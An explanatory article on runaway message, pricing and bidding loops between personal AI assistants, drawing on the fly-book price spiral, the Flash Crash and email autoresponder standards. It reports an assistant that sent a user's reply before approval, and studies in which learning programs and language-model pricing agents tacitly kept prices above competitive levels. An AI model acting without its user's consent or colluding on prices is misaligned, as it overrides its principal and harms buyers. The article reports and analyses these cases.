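# Runaway feedback loops between personal AI assistants that reply, schedule and bargain for people

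## What is a runaway loop between two people's AI assistants?

A runaway loop between AI assistants is an exchange in which two assistants, each acting for a different person, keep answering each other after the exchange has stopped being useful to either person. These personal assistants are AI agents that read a person's messages and act on them by replying, booking or buying. The person an assistant acts for is its principal. The other party to the exchange is its counterpart, which may be another assistant, a simpler program or a human being. A loop can continue at a steady pace, generate a rapidly growing number of messages, or push a price or a promise far past anything the two principals wanted. The problem is older than AI agents, since email autoresponders, which send a fixed reply to whatever arrives, could already trigger each other.

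Suppose Ana and Ben want to have dinner. Each has an assistant with access to their mail and calendar, and each has told it to be helpful and to answer every message. Ana's assistant proposes Thursday at seven. Ben's accepts and suggests a restaurant. Ana's books the table and confirms. The task is finished after three messages, but Ben's assistant has to answer the confirmation, so it sends thanks. Ana's replies that it was no trouble, and Ben's wishes Ana a pleasant week. Each courtesy triggers another while Ana and Ben are asleep, because neither of them told their assistant when to stop.

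Both assistants are working correctly here. "Answer every message" is a sensible instruction when the other party is a person, because people get bored, go to bed, or see that a conversation is over. The instruction implicitly relies on the other party to stop replying, and a second assistant with the same instruction won't.

### What personal assistants can do

By the end of 2026 several companies offered assistants that could do everything the dinner case needs. One of the most talked about was Instinct, from a startup of the same name. Its founder, Noah Shinn, described it in *对话Instinct创始人* (2026), an interview on the Chinese business news site Huxiu. Instinct has its own phone number, email address and cloud computer. Users text it, call it or forward mail to it, as they would with a human assistant, rather than use an app. It can log in to a website, fetch the verification code from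 the user's inbox, pay with the user's bank card and cancel a subscription from start to finish.

Meta launched a competitor, Muse, in September 2026 for adults in the United States. Muse sends email, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates for its user, who can reach it through its own app or WhatsApp (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*). OpenAI launched assistants named dots three weeks later. Its Japanese launch page, *dots のご紹介* (2026), describes an always-on agent that can connect to more than 4,000 apps and that people can reach by text message, voice or workplace chat. On December 2, OpenAI extended dots to ChatGPT's Plus, Pro and Business plans worldwide.

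Requiring a person's approval for each message would in principle break most loops, since the person would refuse to send a fourth thank-you. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, the assistant notices that a television has dropped in price since the user bought it, and starts a refund request once the user agrees. But an assistant can also act before the user approves. Bhatia (2026), who reviewed Instinct after using it for a month in *I've been using an AI agent for a month*, was still drafting a reply to a company's press representative when Instinct sent it. No harm came of it, and Bhatia then told the assistant always to ask first. People may also tire of being asked. Ben Hylak, who writes about AI products, expects that a barrage of permission requests will lead people to switch the requests off altogether. Hylak (2026), in *Agent to Agent communication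 is coming. How will it work?*, is writing about security, but the point applies equally to two-line courtesies, which nobody wants to approve by hand.

Much of an assistant's activity also happens out of its user's sight. Unlike a chatbot, which runs when someone types to it, an assistant checks mail, calendars and payments all day. Shinn expects more than 90% of tokens (the units of text, each roughly a short word, in which companies measure and bill a language model's use) to go on background work that users never see. That forecast comes from someone selling the product, but a shift toward background work is plausible. A loop that starts there can run for a long time before anyone opens the thread.

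### How many people use them

The best adoption figure is for Muse. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told analysts in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*). Fewer people may use Muse actively, and fewer still may let it send mail unsupervised. Instinct still required an invitation code at the end of September.

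Figures for chatbot use are much larger and easy to confuse with these. About half of US adults said in February 2026 that they use AI chatbots, up from a third in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026). The full survey report by Pew Research Center (2026) puts daily use at roughly one in four. But chatbots mostly answer their own users, and two people's chatbots do not normally exchange messages. Fewer people are willing to let an AI act for them, at least when money is involved. YouGov, a polling company, found that 56% of Americans would not let an AI shop for them at all, and another 24% would insist on approving every transaction. That leaves about a fifth who would accept any independent spending. People may well be more willing to let an AI reply for them than spend their money.

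For loops, the share of people with an assistant matters less than the share of pairs in which both people have one, which is roughly the square of the first share. Ten million accounts come to about one for every forty people in the two countries. If every account belonged to someone whose assistant answers mail, and people wrote to each other at random, about one pair in 1,600 would have an assistant at both ends. If one person in four had such an assistant, it would be one pair in sixteen. The real figure is probably higher, because friends and colleagues tend to take up the same products, but a tenfold rise in users would still bring something like a hundredfold rise in exchanges between assistants.

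### How far assistants already contact each other

Hylak reproduces two posts from September 2026 that describe such meetings. In one, a user had asked their Instinct to ask their sister's Instinct for a Netflix code, and joked about never having to talk to family again. In the other, a user told their Instinct to plan a surprise with their boyfriend's Instinct, which then texted the boyfriend. These are anecdotes, posted because they were funny, and neither describes a loop. The second does show that the other assistant works for somebody else, so it isn't bound by what a user tells their own assistant about secrecy or about when to stop.

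Shinn describes more routine uses. When two people both have Instinct, their assistants can agree on a meeting time and put it in both calendars. One group of about six friends has its assistants plan a weekly outing based on everyone's free time, interests and recent Spotify listening. Once, the assistants also ordered a large car and planned the sequence of pickups. Users set permissions according to the relationship. A spouse's assistant may see nearly everything, while a colleague's may see only free slots and mail about a shared project. These permissions govern what one assistant can learn from another but not how long the two can keep talking, so even a pair with very narrow permissions can exchange pleasantries all night.

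### Loop gain

In a feedback loop, a process's output comes back to it as input. Two assistants in conversation form one automatically, because Ben's assistant reads each message from Ana's before it replies, and Ana's does the same with Ben's. A turn is one message from one side, and a round is one message from each side.

Whether the loop calms down or runs away depends on its loop gain, the factor by which each round multiplies a quantity that passes between the assistants. This quantity could be a price, the gap between two offers, or the number of messages awaiting an answer. If Ana's assistant multiplies it by *a* in each round and Ben's then multiplies it by *b*, the loop gain is *g* = *a* × *b*. A quantity that starts at *x* is *x* × *g*ⁿ after *n* rounds.

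A disturbance dies out when the gain is below 1, as in most successful haggling. Suppose Ben's assistant asks $200 for a used bicycle, Ana's offers $100, and their concessions halve the gap each round, so *g* = 0.5. The gap shrinks from $100 to $50, then to $25, and is 78 cents after seven rounds.

With a gain of exactly 1, the disturbance persists at a constant rate. Each thank-you in the dinner case draws one reply, so one message is always waiting for an answer. At one message every 30 seconds, the two assistants send 960 messages in an eight-hour night.

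With a gain above 1, the quantity grows exponentially. Suppose both assistants are bidding for the same concert ticket, and each is told to beat the other's latest bid by 5%. The gain per round is 1.05 × 1.05, or about 1.10. If a round takes a minute, a $100 bid reaches $265 after ten minutes and about $13,150 after fifty.

A language model may answer one courtesy and ignore the next, so a probability of replying describes a real assistant better than a fixed multiplier does. If each assistant answers any given courtesy with probability *p*, the expected length of the exchange, counting the first courtesy, is 1 + *p* + *p*² + …, which equals 1/(1 − *p*). That is ten messages at *p* = 0.9 and a hundred at *p* = 0.99. At *p* = 1 the exchange never ends. The loop gain in the first two cases is *p*², or 0.81 and 0.98, so both exchanges eventually end, but the second is ten times as long on average.

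The gain can also drift during an exchange, because the model rereads the earlier messages each time and may respond differently to the fortieth message than to the fourth. Growth always meets a limit eventually, such as a card limit, a provider's cap on messages, or a principal who wakes up. The formula describes a stretch of conversation in which both sides' habits stay the same.

### Kinds of loop

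Five patterns recur when assistants reply, schedule or bargain. Deadlock is included because the same pairs of instructions produce it and the other four, although it is not strictly a loop, since it may involve no messages.

| Kind | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent loop | The exchange goes on at a steady rate because neither side ends it. | Two assistants answer each other's thanks for a dinner booking all night. |
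| Branching loop | Each message causes more than one further message. | Two assistants answer every message about a changed appointment twice, once by email and once by text. |
| Escalating loop | A price, a commitment or the tone grows with each round. | Two assistants keep outbidding each other by 5% for one ticket. |
| Deadlock | No agreement is possible because each side waits for, or insists on, something the other will not give. | A buyer's assistant waits for a price while the seller's assistant waits for an offer. |
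| Livelock | Both sides keep acting but the task makes no progress. | One assistant proposes Tuesday as the other proposes Thursday, and both then switch to the other's day, over and over. |

A runaway loop can show up in one quantity and not in another. In the branching example, the number of messages doubles on each turn and so quadruples in each round. After five rounds, a single notice has turned into 1,024 unanswered messages, which anyone counting messages would spot. The bidding war over the ticket has a gain of exactly 1 in messages, but after twenty polite, evenly spaced emails the price has gone up by 165%. A limit on the price would catch this loop earlier than a limit on the number of messages.

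Livelock is harder to spot than a persistent loop because each message looks like work. The two assistants trading Tuesday for Thursday have an unfinished task and a good reason to continue, whereas the dinner was already booked when the thanking began. The patterns also overlap. Two assistants deadlocked over a price may fall silent, or they may keep rewording their positions, which is livelock. Branching happens easily in groups. If six friends' assistants share one thread and each answers every message from the others, one suggestion draws five replies, and those five draw twenty-five.

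### Two owners and no shared supervisor

Engineers already know these loops from systems in which one company runs all the agents. That company writes all the instructions, keeps all the logs, pays the whole bill and can switch everything off at once. Hylak distinguishes such systems from the kind discussed here, in which one person's product talks to another person's.

Ana and Ben have none of those advantages. Their assistants serve two people, who want the same thing when arranging dinner but opposite things when bargaining over a bicycle. The assistants may also come from two makers, with different models and different limits. Nobody supervises both assistants. Neither assistant has access to the other's instructions, so the rule that Ben's must answer everything is hidden from Ana's.

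The loop gain is the product of two factors, and before the exchange starts each owner knows only one of them. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a spare ticket to resell. Ana's assistant always lists hers at 1% below Ben's price to undercut him. Ben has the better seat, so his assistant always lists it at 20% above Ana's price. Each rule is reasonable by itself, but together they give a gain of 0.99 × 1.20, or 1.188, and both prices double about every four rounds. Two booksellers' pricing programs once drove the price of a book on fly genetics to an absurd level in this way. Neither owner could have found the fault by rereading their own instructions, though either assistant could have measured the gain from a few rounds of the other's prices.

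The meetings between assistants that Hylak and Shinn describe fall somewhere between the two arrangements. They involve two principals but one maker, since both assistants are Instinct. That maker could count the messages on both sides and stop the exchange. It can't do this when its assistant writes to one from Meta or OpenAI, which requires only that each assistant have an email address.

Ordinary software around the models can still stop a loop between two assistants. Code on either side can count messages and add up money without understanding a word, and either side can end the loop on its own by not answering. But the code cannot easily tell whether the message it leaves unanswered is another thank-you or a note that the restaurant has closed. Hylak concludes that once agents talk to each other, such software can no longer enforce anything, and that safety will have to come from something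 more like social skill in the models themselves. This goes too far for loops, but it has considerable merit for privacy, because whether a question about someone's shopping is innocent depends on what it means.

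## How did automatic pricing and trading programs drive each other to absurd prices?

In the spring of 2011, two Amazon booksellers, profnath and bordeebook, were each offering a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's out-of-print 1992 book on developmental biology, and their programs pushed up each other's prices. Michael Eisen, a biologist at Berkeley, found out when a researcher in the lab went to buy a copy. Eisen recalls in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011) that Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91 plus $3.99 shipping.

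### Two multipliers

Eisen thought it was a joke at first. But both sellers were large, with thousands of customer ratings each, and by the next day both copies cost nearly $2.8 million. Eisen kept reloading the page and worked out the pattern. Once a day profnath's program set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's, and some hours later bordeebook's program set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

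Multiplying the two figures gives a loop gain, or growth per round, of 0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684. Each round therefore raised both prices by about 27%, and three rounds slightly more than doubled them. The more expensive copy cost $2,198,177.95 when Eisen's lab first saw it, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Ten rounds multiply that price by 1.2684¹⁰, or about 10.78, to roughly $23.7 million. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18.

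If the cheaper copy started at around $100 and rose at the same rate, it needed about 41 rounds to reach $1.73 million, so the programs had probably been raising prices for some six weeks before the lab looked. The price would have passed $500 within the first week, already a strange price for a book with used copies listed at $35.54. Neither program seems to have taken those used copies into account.

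Either rule alone is harmless. If a human seller had kept a copy at $100, profnath's program alone would have listed its copy at $99.83, or bordeebook's alone at $127.06, and the price would have stayed there. Either seller could have stopped the climb by lowering its multiplier until the product of the two was 1 or less. For profnath that meant a multiplier of at most 1/1.270589, or about 0.787, a discount of 21% instead of 0.17%. For bordeebook it meant cutting its markup from 27% to 0.17%. The table shows some combinations.

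| profnath's multiplier | bordeebook's multiplier | Gain per round | What happens to both prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9983 | 1.270589 | 1.268 | They double about every three rounds. |
| 0.78 | 1.270589 | 0.991 | They fall by about 0.9% a round. |
| 0.9983 | 1.001 | 0.9993 | They fall by about 0.07% a round. |
| 0.9983 | 0.9983 | 0.997 | They fall by about 0.3% a round. |

The last three rows avoid the explosion, but a pair of rules that only multiply will slowly carry prices toward zero whenever the gain is below 1, so the sellers would still need a floor. A fixed limit is a better repair than a new multiplier. If bordeebook's program had been capped at $200, profnath's would have stopped at $199.66, with both multipliers unchanged. Eisen saw no sign that either program had such a limit.

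Eisen could only guess at the sellers' motives. Profnath presumably had the book and wanted to be slightly cheaper than anyone else. Bordeebook's rule is odder, since it guaranteed the higher price. Eisen's preferred explanation is that bordeebook didn't have a copy. It had far more customer ratings and could hope that some buyers would pay extra for a trusted seller. If someone ordered the book, bordeebook would buy profnath's copy and resell it, with the markup covering the cost. This approach can work as long as the other seller's price doesn't depend on bordeebook's.

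On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. Eisen assumed that somebody had finally noticed. But the reset did not stop the price from climbing. The publishing executive Kent Anderson observed in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* that it was back up to $237.19 by April 23. The old multipliers would not have produced that figure, so one of the sellers may have changed something in between.

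### The Flash Crash

There is no record of anyone paying a million dollars for the fly book, but on May 6, 2010, automatic programs did complete trades at absurd prices, in an episode known as the Flash Crash. Staff of the two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, investigated it together. *The Flash Crash*, a paper by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes the staff report at length. The trouble began in the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 index of large US companies. One contract was then worth about $50,000.

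At 2:32 p.m. New York time, a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 of these contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how quickly that used up the order. The early buyers included high-frequency traders, firms whose programs trade within fractions of a second and keep their holdings small. When they had bought as much as they wanted, they began to sell, largely to each other. In one 14-second stretch, these firms traded more than 27,000 contracts while adding only about 200 to their combined holdings, according to the regulators' staff.

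This churning mattered because the sell program set its pace by trading volume. Each contract it sold added one contract to the volume, which by itself led the program to sell only 0.09 of another contract. But if other traders resold that contract several times within the minute, every resale added to the volume too. At about eleven trades per contract sold, the program would sell one more contract for each one it had just sold, and the loop gain would reach 1. It is unclear whether trading ever reached that level. Still, the 9% rule was based on heavy volume being a sign of willing buyers, and in those seconds the volume came mostly from traders passing the same contracts around.

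By 2:45:28, standing orders to buy totaled fewer than 1,050 contracts, under 1% of the level at the start of the day. The price then fell 12.75 points in about half a second on sales of 1,100 contracts, according to the exchange's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee (2010). The drop triggered an automatic safeguard that halted trading for five seconds.

The safeguard dealt with stop orders, which are standing instructions to sell once the price falls to a chosen level. Each sale can push the price down far enough to trigger the next order. If such a chain would move the E-mini's price more than 6 points either way, the exchange's system paused trading. Traders could still enter, change or cancel orders during the pause. The market then reopened with an auction, as it did every morning. CME Group, which runs the exchange, found that the price rose more than 40 points in the next three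 minutes.

The timing makes it plausible that the pause turned the E-mini around by giving buyers time to arrive while the price held still. One event can't prove this, because buyers might have come at that price anyway. The pause covered only that market, and many individual shares and funds kept falling after the E-mini had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices were back to sensible levels by 3:08.

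Researchers disagree about how much of the crash to blame on programs reacting to each other. Kirilenko and colleagues examined every E-mini trade on the day of the crash and the three days before it, using data that identified the account behind each trade. High-frequency traders' buying and selling followed price changes in the same way during the crash as on the ordinary days. Their trading could still have made the fall worse, because from second to second they tended to buy as the price rose and sell as it fell. They and the other short-term intermediaries also had too little capacity to absorb the fund's order. Their combined holdings never exceeded 6,000 contracts on any of the four days, while the fund wanted to sell 75,000. An order that large might have caused a steep fall even without feedback.

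Other studies, which Kirilenko and colleagues summarize, emphasize different causes. Easley and co-authors found unusual signs of one-sided, informed trading in the hours before the crash. Menkveld and Yueshen argue that the usual link between the E-mini and a fund tracking the same index may have broken down, so that buyers in one market stopped supporting the other. Accounts also differ on how the selling fund's program traded. The data firm Nanex held that it never sold at whatever price buyers were offering, whereas Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its orders did. The fly book's price rose without any outside shock, but the Flash Crash involved an enormous one, which feedback seems to have amplified, though it is unclear by how much.

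### High prices that stay put

In both episodes, prices became so absurd that a person or a safeguard stepped in. But a loop can also do harm while its prices hardly move, because a low gain makes prices settle without ensuring that they settle at a reasonable level. Suppose two sellers of the same item, which would cost $12 if they competed hard, each set their price at $10 plus half of the other's. The gain per round is 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so any disturbance soon dies out and both prices settle at $20 (10 + 0.5 × 20 = 20). Buyers overpay by $8 every time, and a monitor that checks only for rising prices would not detect the problem.

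Learning programs can arrive at such prices without anyone writing a rule that produces them. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put pairs of simple learning programs in a simulated market. Each program chose among 15 prices and stored only the last price each of them had charged. For each combination of last prices, it estimated the long-term profit from each price it could charge next. After every sale period, it moved the estimate for the price it had just charged part of the way toward the profit it had made plus the discounted value of its best next move. It usually chose the price with the highest estimate but sometimes tried one at random, less often as time went on.

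Calvano and colleagues measured the result as a profit gain, Δ = (π − πᴺ) / (πᴹ − πᴺ), where π is the programs' eventual profit, πᴺ is the profit under ordinary competition and πᴹ is the profit if both behaved as a single monopolist. Δ is 0 under competition and 1 under monopoly. The programs reached 0.7 to 0.9, although nobody had told them to cooperate and they could communicate only through prices.

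Retaliation held the prices up. When one program cut its price, the other cut too for a while, and then both gradually returned to the old level. When the experimenters made the programs care little about future profit, the gain fell from over 80% to 16%, and it was also modest when the programs had no memory. So the programs kept their prices high because they had learned that undercutting wouldn't be profitable. The feedback between them made price cuts die out, which helped the sellers at their customers' expense.

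The obvious objection is that the programs learn slowly. In a typical setting they needed 850,000 periods to settle, which is about 19 months at one price change a minute and more than 2,300 years at one a day. Prices started rising much earlier, but sellers in a real market might well have changed their software by then. The result also depends on the kind of market. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven standard learning programs in a simpler market where the cheapest seller gets every customer. Most pairs of programs ended up with prices close to cost.

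Evidence from real sellers comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, inferred which stations had bought it from sudden changes in behavior, such as how often a station changed its price and how fast it reacted to rivals. In places with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. Margins did not rise at stations with no local competitor. Clark and Ershov (2023), in a summary of the same research also titled *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, put the average rise in margins at about 15%, and at almost 40% in the small markets where every station had adopted the software.

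The pattern fits the simulations fairly well. In an earlier version of the study, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2021) found that margins in two-station markets did not start to rise until about a year after both stations had adopted the software. Stations also became quicker to match a rival's price cut, but no quicker to match an increase. The researchers had to guess which stations had the software from how their prices moved, which is a weakness because a station might change its pricing for some other reason. Even so, better demand forecasting should have helped a lone station too, and it is hard to see why it would raise margins only where every rival had the same kind of tool.

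Pricing programs can also keep prices high without learning. If two sellers match each other's prices, both multipliers are 1, so the gain is 1 and the starting price persists. In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026) had people build if-then pricing rules on a dashboard modeled on commercial tools, then had the rules compete for 50 periods. Warning participants about price wars led to higher prices, and so did offering them a ready-made matching rule, mostly because participants started higher and chose gentler rules. Prices changed little after the start. When language models built the rules instead, models that reason before answering ended up with substantially higher prices than the human participants, while models without that ability ended up with low prices.

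When language models set prices themselves, the results vary with the set-up. Bichler and colleagues gave some models the full record of recent prices, including the rival's, and asked for one price per period. Pairs of these models kept prices well above cost. Other models received a summary of past results and chose a spread of prices for the next 25 periods, and pairs of these drifted toward cost. Pairing one model of each kind sometimes produced a cycle in which one model held a high price as an anchor, its rival sold just below it, and the first occasionally cut its price to win some sales before raising it again. Prices kept moving but stayed above cost on average.

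Instructing pricing models not to collude does not reliably keep prices down. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) reports that a plain instruction not to collude brought prices down almost to cost. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, used a different model and found that a warning in the prompt lowered prices but left them above the competitive level. Charging the sellers for the expected damage to customers worked better, and adding a new seller that priced at random worked best. In some markets, algorithms seem to help buyers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) presents evidence that prices may be lower where programs both set prices and bid for advertising.

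### What carries over to personal assistants

The fly-book programs applied the same two multipliers every day, whether the book was priced at $100 or $20 million. A language model selling a used textbook would probably not ask $2 million, because its general knowledge includes roughly what textbooks cost. It would be more likely to ask $180 for a book worth $90, and an assistant told to stay just below the competition may treat the competitor's price as the best evidence of what the book is worth. A price limit that the owner sets in advance can therefore catch a spiral earlier than general knowledge can. Fixed formulas have the advantage of being easier to predict than flexible judgment. Eisen could predict the next price to about five significant digits, but nobody can write down an assistant's multiplier with such confidence.

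A program that follows a predictable rule can be exploited by a counterpart that doesn't. Eisen and friends soon wondered how someone might profit from knowing exactly how the two sellers would respond. Language models can exploit this kind of predictability. When Bichler and colleagues set them against simple undercutting rules, the models kept prices up by posting a high price for the rule to follow. A personal assistant with a rigid instruction, such as always bidding 5% above the last offer, would be similarly exposed to a counterpart that noticed the pattern. The exchange would look like an escalating loop, although only the assistant would be stuck in it.

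Stable overpricing of the kind that Calvano and colleagues found requires repeated dealings, because a seller can punish a rival's price cut only if they compete again. Two assistants haggling over one bicycle don't deal with each other repeatedly, but assistants that resell tickets for their users every week on the same site might.

The fly book's price did little damage because it was only an offer. Readers could buy a used copy for $35.54, and profnath could correct the listing at no cost. The Flash Crash trades were completed sales, and exchanges had to cancel many of them afterwards. A runaway price is only embarrassing while a personal assistant is exchanging offers, but once the assistant can accept an offer and pay with its user's card, the first absurd price it agrees to may cost real money. Two assistants from different makers also have no single operator that can pause them both,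 whereas the E-mini's operator could stop all trading for five seconds.

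## How did email stop automatic replies from answering each other?

Long before AI assistants raised the same problem, anyone could run a program that answered email, and nobody controlled both ends of an exchange. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), a proposed internet standard known to engineers as RFC 3834, set out most of the rules that keep such programs from answering each other.

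### How the loops start

Suppose Ana emails Ben a question, switches on her out-of-office reply and leaves for two weeks. Ben is already away, so his program replies that he is on holiday. Her program treats that notice as new mail and replies that she is on holiday too. His program then sends its notice again, and the exchange continues. If each program takes a minute to reply, they exchange 1,440 notices a day, or about 20,000 before Ana gets back. This is a persistent loop with a gain of 1, because each notice causes exactly one more.

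An out-of-office reply can also get into a loop with other kinds of program, such as one that runs mailing lists. *Infinite loops with Auto-Reply*, a bug report for the mailing list program GNU Mailman, describes a subscriber who came back from vacation to 3,500 messages saying that her post was waiting for a moderator's approval. The "posts" were her own away notices, and each message from the list had triggered another one.

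Mailing lists make the fault worse because a list sends each message on to every subscriber. If an out-of-office program replies to the list's address, everyone receives the notice, including the person who is away, whose program then answers it. A subscriber to the SunSpots mailing list described this happening in 1989, in *Having fun in KY, wish you were here*. One such program keeps a single notice going around, and every subscriber gets a copy each time. With three such programs on the list, each notice causes three more, so the tenth round alone brings every subscriber 3¹⁰, or 59,049, notices.

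In August 2022, one automatic-reply program sent 477 copies of the same notice to a mailing list at RIPE, a forum for European network operators. *Autoresponders* (2022), by Spain's national computer security team, INCIBE-CERT, lists what went wrong. The program answered every message without a waiting period, answered mailing lists, and answered its own notice when the list sent it back. It had also started running only when its owner returned to the office. The owner apologized the same day in *Apologies for spam* (Davies, 2022).

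Two programs can also produce a branching loop without many subscribers. Evermann (2001), in *mail loops*, reconstructed one from a university mail server. Someone had sent a request to the program that managed a mailing list and then gone on holiday. When the program replied, the person's copy of Outlook sent back two vacation notices. The list program couldn't understand either notice and returned an error message for each, which drew four more notices. If the number doubles each round, the twentieth round produces about a million notices. Evermann noted that even one notice per message would have been a problem.

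### Sorcerer's apprentice mode

Moore calls this fault "sorcerer's apprentice mode". A program with this bug responds to one message by sending several, each of which triggers the same bug when it arrives. The name comes from Goethe's poem about an apprentice who chops an enchanted, water-carrying broom in half and gets two brooms.

Even one round of automatic replies can create millions of emails, as happened at Microsoft in 2006. Microsoft's *It's Bedlam all over again…* (2006) recounts that someone sent a message to an internal list of 2,500 people with the list itself as the sender, then tried to recall it. Outlook reports to the sender whether a recall has worked. Since the sender was the list, 2,500 copies of Outlook each sent a report to 2,500 people, for a total of 6.25 million emails and about 36 gigabytes. Mail backed up for several hours, but the servers kept running.

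The storm ended by itself because no program answered the reports. If every delivered report had triggered one more automatic message to the list, the next round would have been 2,500 times larger, with more than 15 billion emails.

People can cause storms too. Microsoft's *Me Too!* (2004) describes an earlier one at the company, which began when someone asked to leave a list of about 13,000 mailboxes and many recipients replied to everybody with "Me too!" An engineer estimated that the storm produced 15.5 million messages in about an hour, including 2.6 million automatic receipts. Microsoft then added a limit on recipients per message to its mail server, but this did not prevent the storm of 2006.

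### The rules for automatic replies

Every email carries header lines that mail programs usually hide. Moore's standard defines one called Auto-Submitted, which shows whether a program sent the message. An automatic reply should have the value "auto-replied", and a message from a scheduled process should have "auto-generated". A responder should mark its own replies and not answer messages that other programs have marked. If Ben's program adds the mark and Ana's checks for it, their exchange ends after two messages, her question and his notice.

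Recognizing an automatic message doesn't help if the program answers it anyway. *Better support for Auto-Submitted*, a discussion among Discourse developers, reports that their forum software correctly detected automatic mail but then replied with a rejection notice. Under some settings, that notice bounced into the inbox the software was reading and started the cycle again.

Under Moore's standard, a program also should not send the same away notice to the same sender more than once within several days. The recommended default is seven days. If only Ana's program follows this rule, it sends Ben one notice and does not reply to his second, so the loop ends after four messages. The same rule would have stopped Evermann's loop after the first pair of notices.

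Another rule stops mail servers from sending failure reports about failure reports. Besides the From line that readers see, an email has a return address on its "envelope", the delivery information that mail servers exchange. Servers send reports of failed deliveries to the envelope address. If that address is faulty, the report fails too, and a report about that failure could fail in turn. RFC 5321 (Klensin, 2008), the specification for passing mail between servers, therefore requires failure reports to have an empty return address and forbids servers to report the failure of any message whose return address is empty.

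Moore's standard extends this to responders. They must not reply to messages with an empty return address, and they may leave the return address of their own notices empty. If Ben's program does this, Ana's program has nowhere to send an answer to his notice, so the loop ends after two messages. This works only if her program replies to the envelope address, as the standard recommends, rather than to the address in the From line.

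To break mailing-list loops, an automatic responder should send an away notice only if the incoming message names the responder's owner in the To line, the Cc line or a similar one, because list mail often names only the list. Responders may also ignore mail that carries a list label. The RIPE list had such a label, according to INCIBE-CERT, so a responder that checked for it would not have replied to the list.

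Finally, a responder should reply to at most one address per incoming message. This keeps a loop from branching, except when the address belongs to a mailing list, which sends the reply to all its members. Each of Microsoft's 2,500 reports, for example, went to one list address and reached 2,500 people.

Some mail services now enforce such limits themselves. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare lets developers write programs that handle incoming mail, but a program can reply to each message only once, and only to the sender, according to Cloudflare's *Threaded replies now possible in Email Workers* (2025). In Cloudflare's example, a language model helps handle the mail, and the limits apply whatever the model writes.

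### Counting Received lines

A message can also circulate without anyone replying to it. If Ana's old account forwards everything to her new one, and the new one forwards everything to the old, a single email goes around indefinitely. Each server that handles it adds a header line beginning with "Received", so the number of these lines is a hop count, a record of how often the message has been passed on. Klensin describes counting them as an effective but rarely optimal way to detect loops, and recommends that servers reject a message only at a high threshold, normally at least 100 lines. The threshold has to be high enough to let ordinary mail through, and some of that mail took as many as 20 hops even in the 1990s, according to *Tools in the war on mail loops* (Bernstein, 1997).

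A high hop limit works well for a persistent loop but badly for a branching one. Bernstein, who wrote the mail server qmail, gives the example of a user with three accounts, each of which forwards all its mail to the other two. The number of copies doubles at every hop. With a limit of 50 hops, the loop does end, but anyone who writes to this user gets back 2⁵⁰ failure notices, or about 1.1 quadrillion.

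Bernstein's remedy was another header line, Delivered-To, in which each forwarding program records its own address. The program refuses any message that already has that address in a Delivered-To line, so it catches the loop on the first trip around. The sender gets a few failure notices if two of the three servers use this check, and a few hundred if only one does, which is still a great improvement.

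Counting Received lines doesn't stop two out-of-office systems from answering each other, because each reply is a new message whose count starts from zero. Cloudflare instead counts entries in the References header, which normally lists the earlier messages in a thread and carries over into each reply. Its service blocks replies to any email with more than 100 entries. If each message adds one entry, this limit would stop the all-night exchange of thanks between Ana's and Ben's AI assistants after about 50 minutes.

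### What one side can do alone

Only three of these rules can protect a careful owner if the program at the other end ignores the conventions, and two of those three have gaps where mailing lists are involved.

| Rule | Loop it breaks | What the other side must do |
|---|---|---|
| Don't answer marked messages. | Two responders | Mark its automatic replies |
| Mark your own replies. | Two responders | Check for the mark |
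| Wait about seven days before repeating a notice to the same sender. | Two responders, or a responder and a list program | Nothing |
| Send notices with an empty return address. | Two responders | Use the envelope address for any automatic reply |
| Never reply to an empty return address. | Failure reports about failure reports | Leave the address empty on its reports |
| Answer only mail that names your owner. | A responder and a mailing list | Nothing, if list mail names only the list |
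| Reply to one recipient only. | Branching loops | Nothing, unless the recipient is a list |
| Reject mail with 100 or more Received lines. | Forwarding loops | Keep the existing lines |

The Auto-Submitted mark depends most on cooperation, and it is often missing. Atlassian's *Jira Service Management not rejecting or filtering automatic reply emails* traces one such failure to out-of-office replies from Microsoft Exchange that reached Atlassian's software without the mark. Martin (2015) wrote a detector for automatic mail, ran it on about 100,000 emails, and found that recognizing such mail reliably is not always easy. Bernstein thought no method could always prevent mail loops, because somebody else's server can defeat any of them. The practical aim was a program that stops a loop despite the usual mistakes at the other end.

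None of the rules requires a program to interpret the text of a message. A responder only needs to read a few header lines and keep a list of the people it has answered. Such a crude method is good enough because withholding a reply does very little harm here. Someone who has already been told that Ben is on holiday doesn't need to be told again.

### Do the rules work for AI assistants?

RFC 3834 defines a "Personal Responder" as a program that replies automatically on behalf of one recipient, and includes any program that analyzes and classifies a message and bases its reply on the result. An AI assistant that answers Ana's mail fits that description, although Moore was writing in 2004 and expected a person to read the reply.

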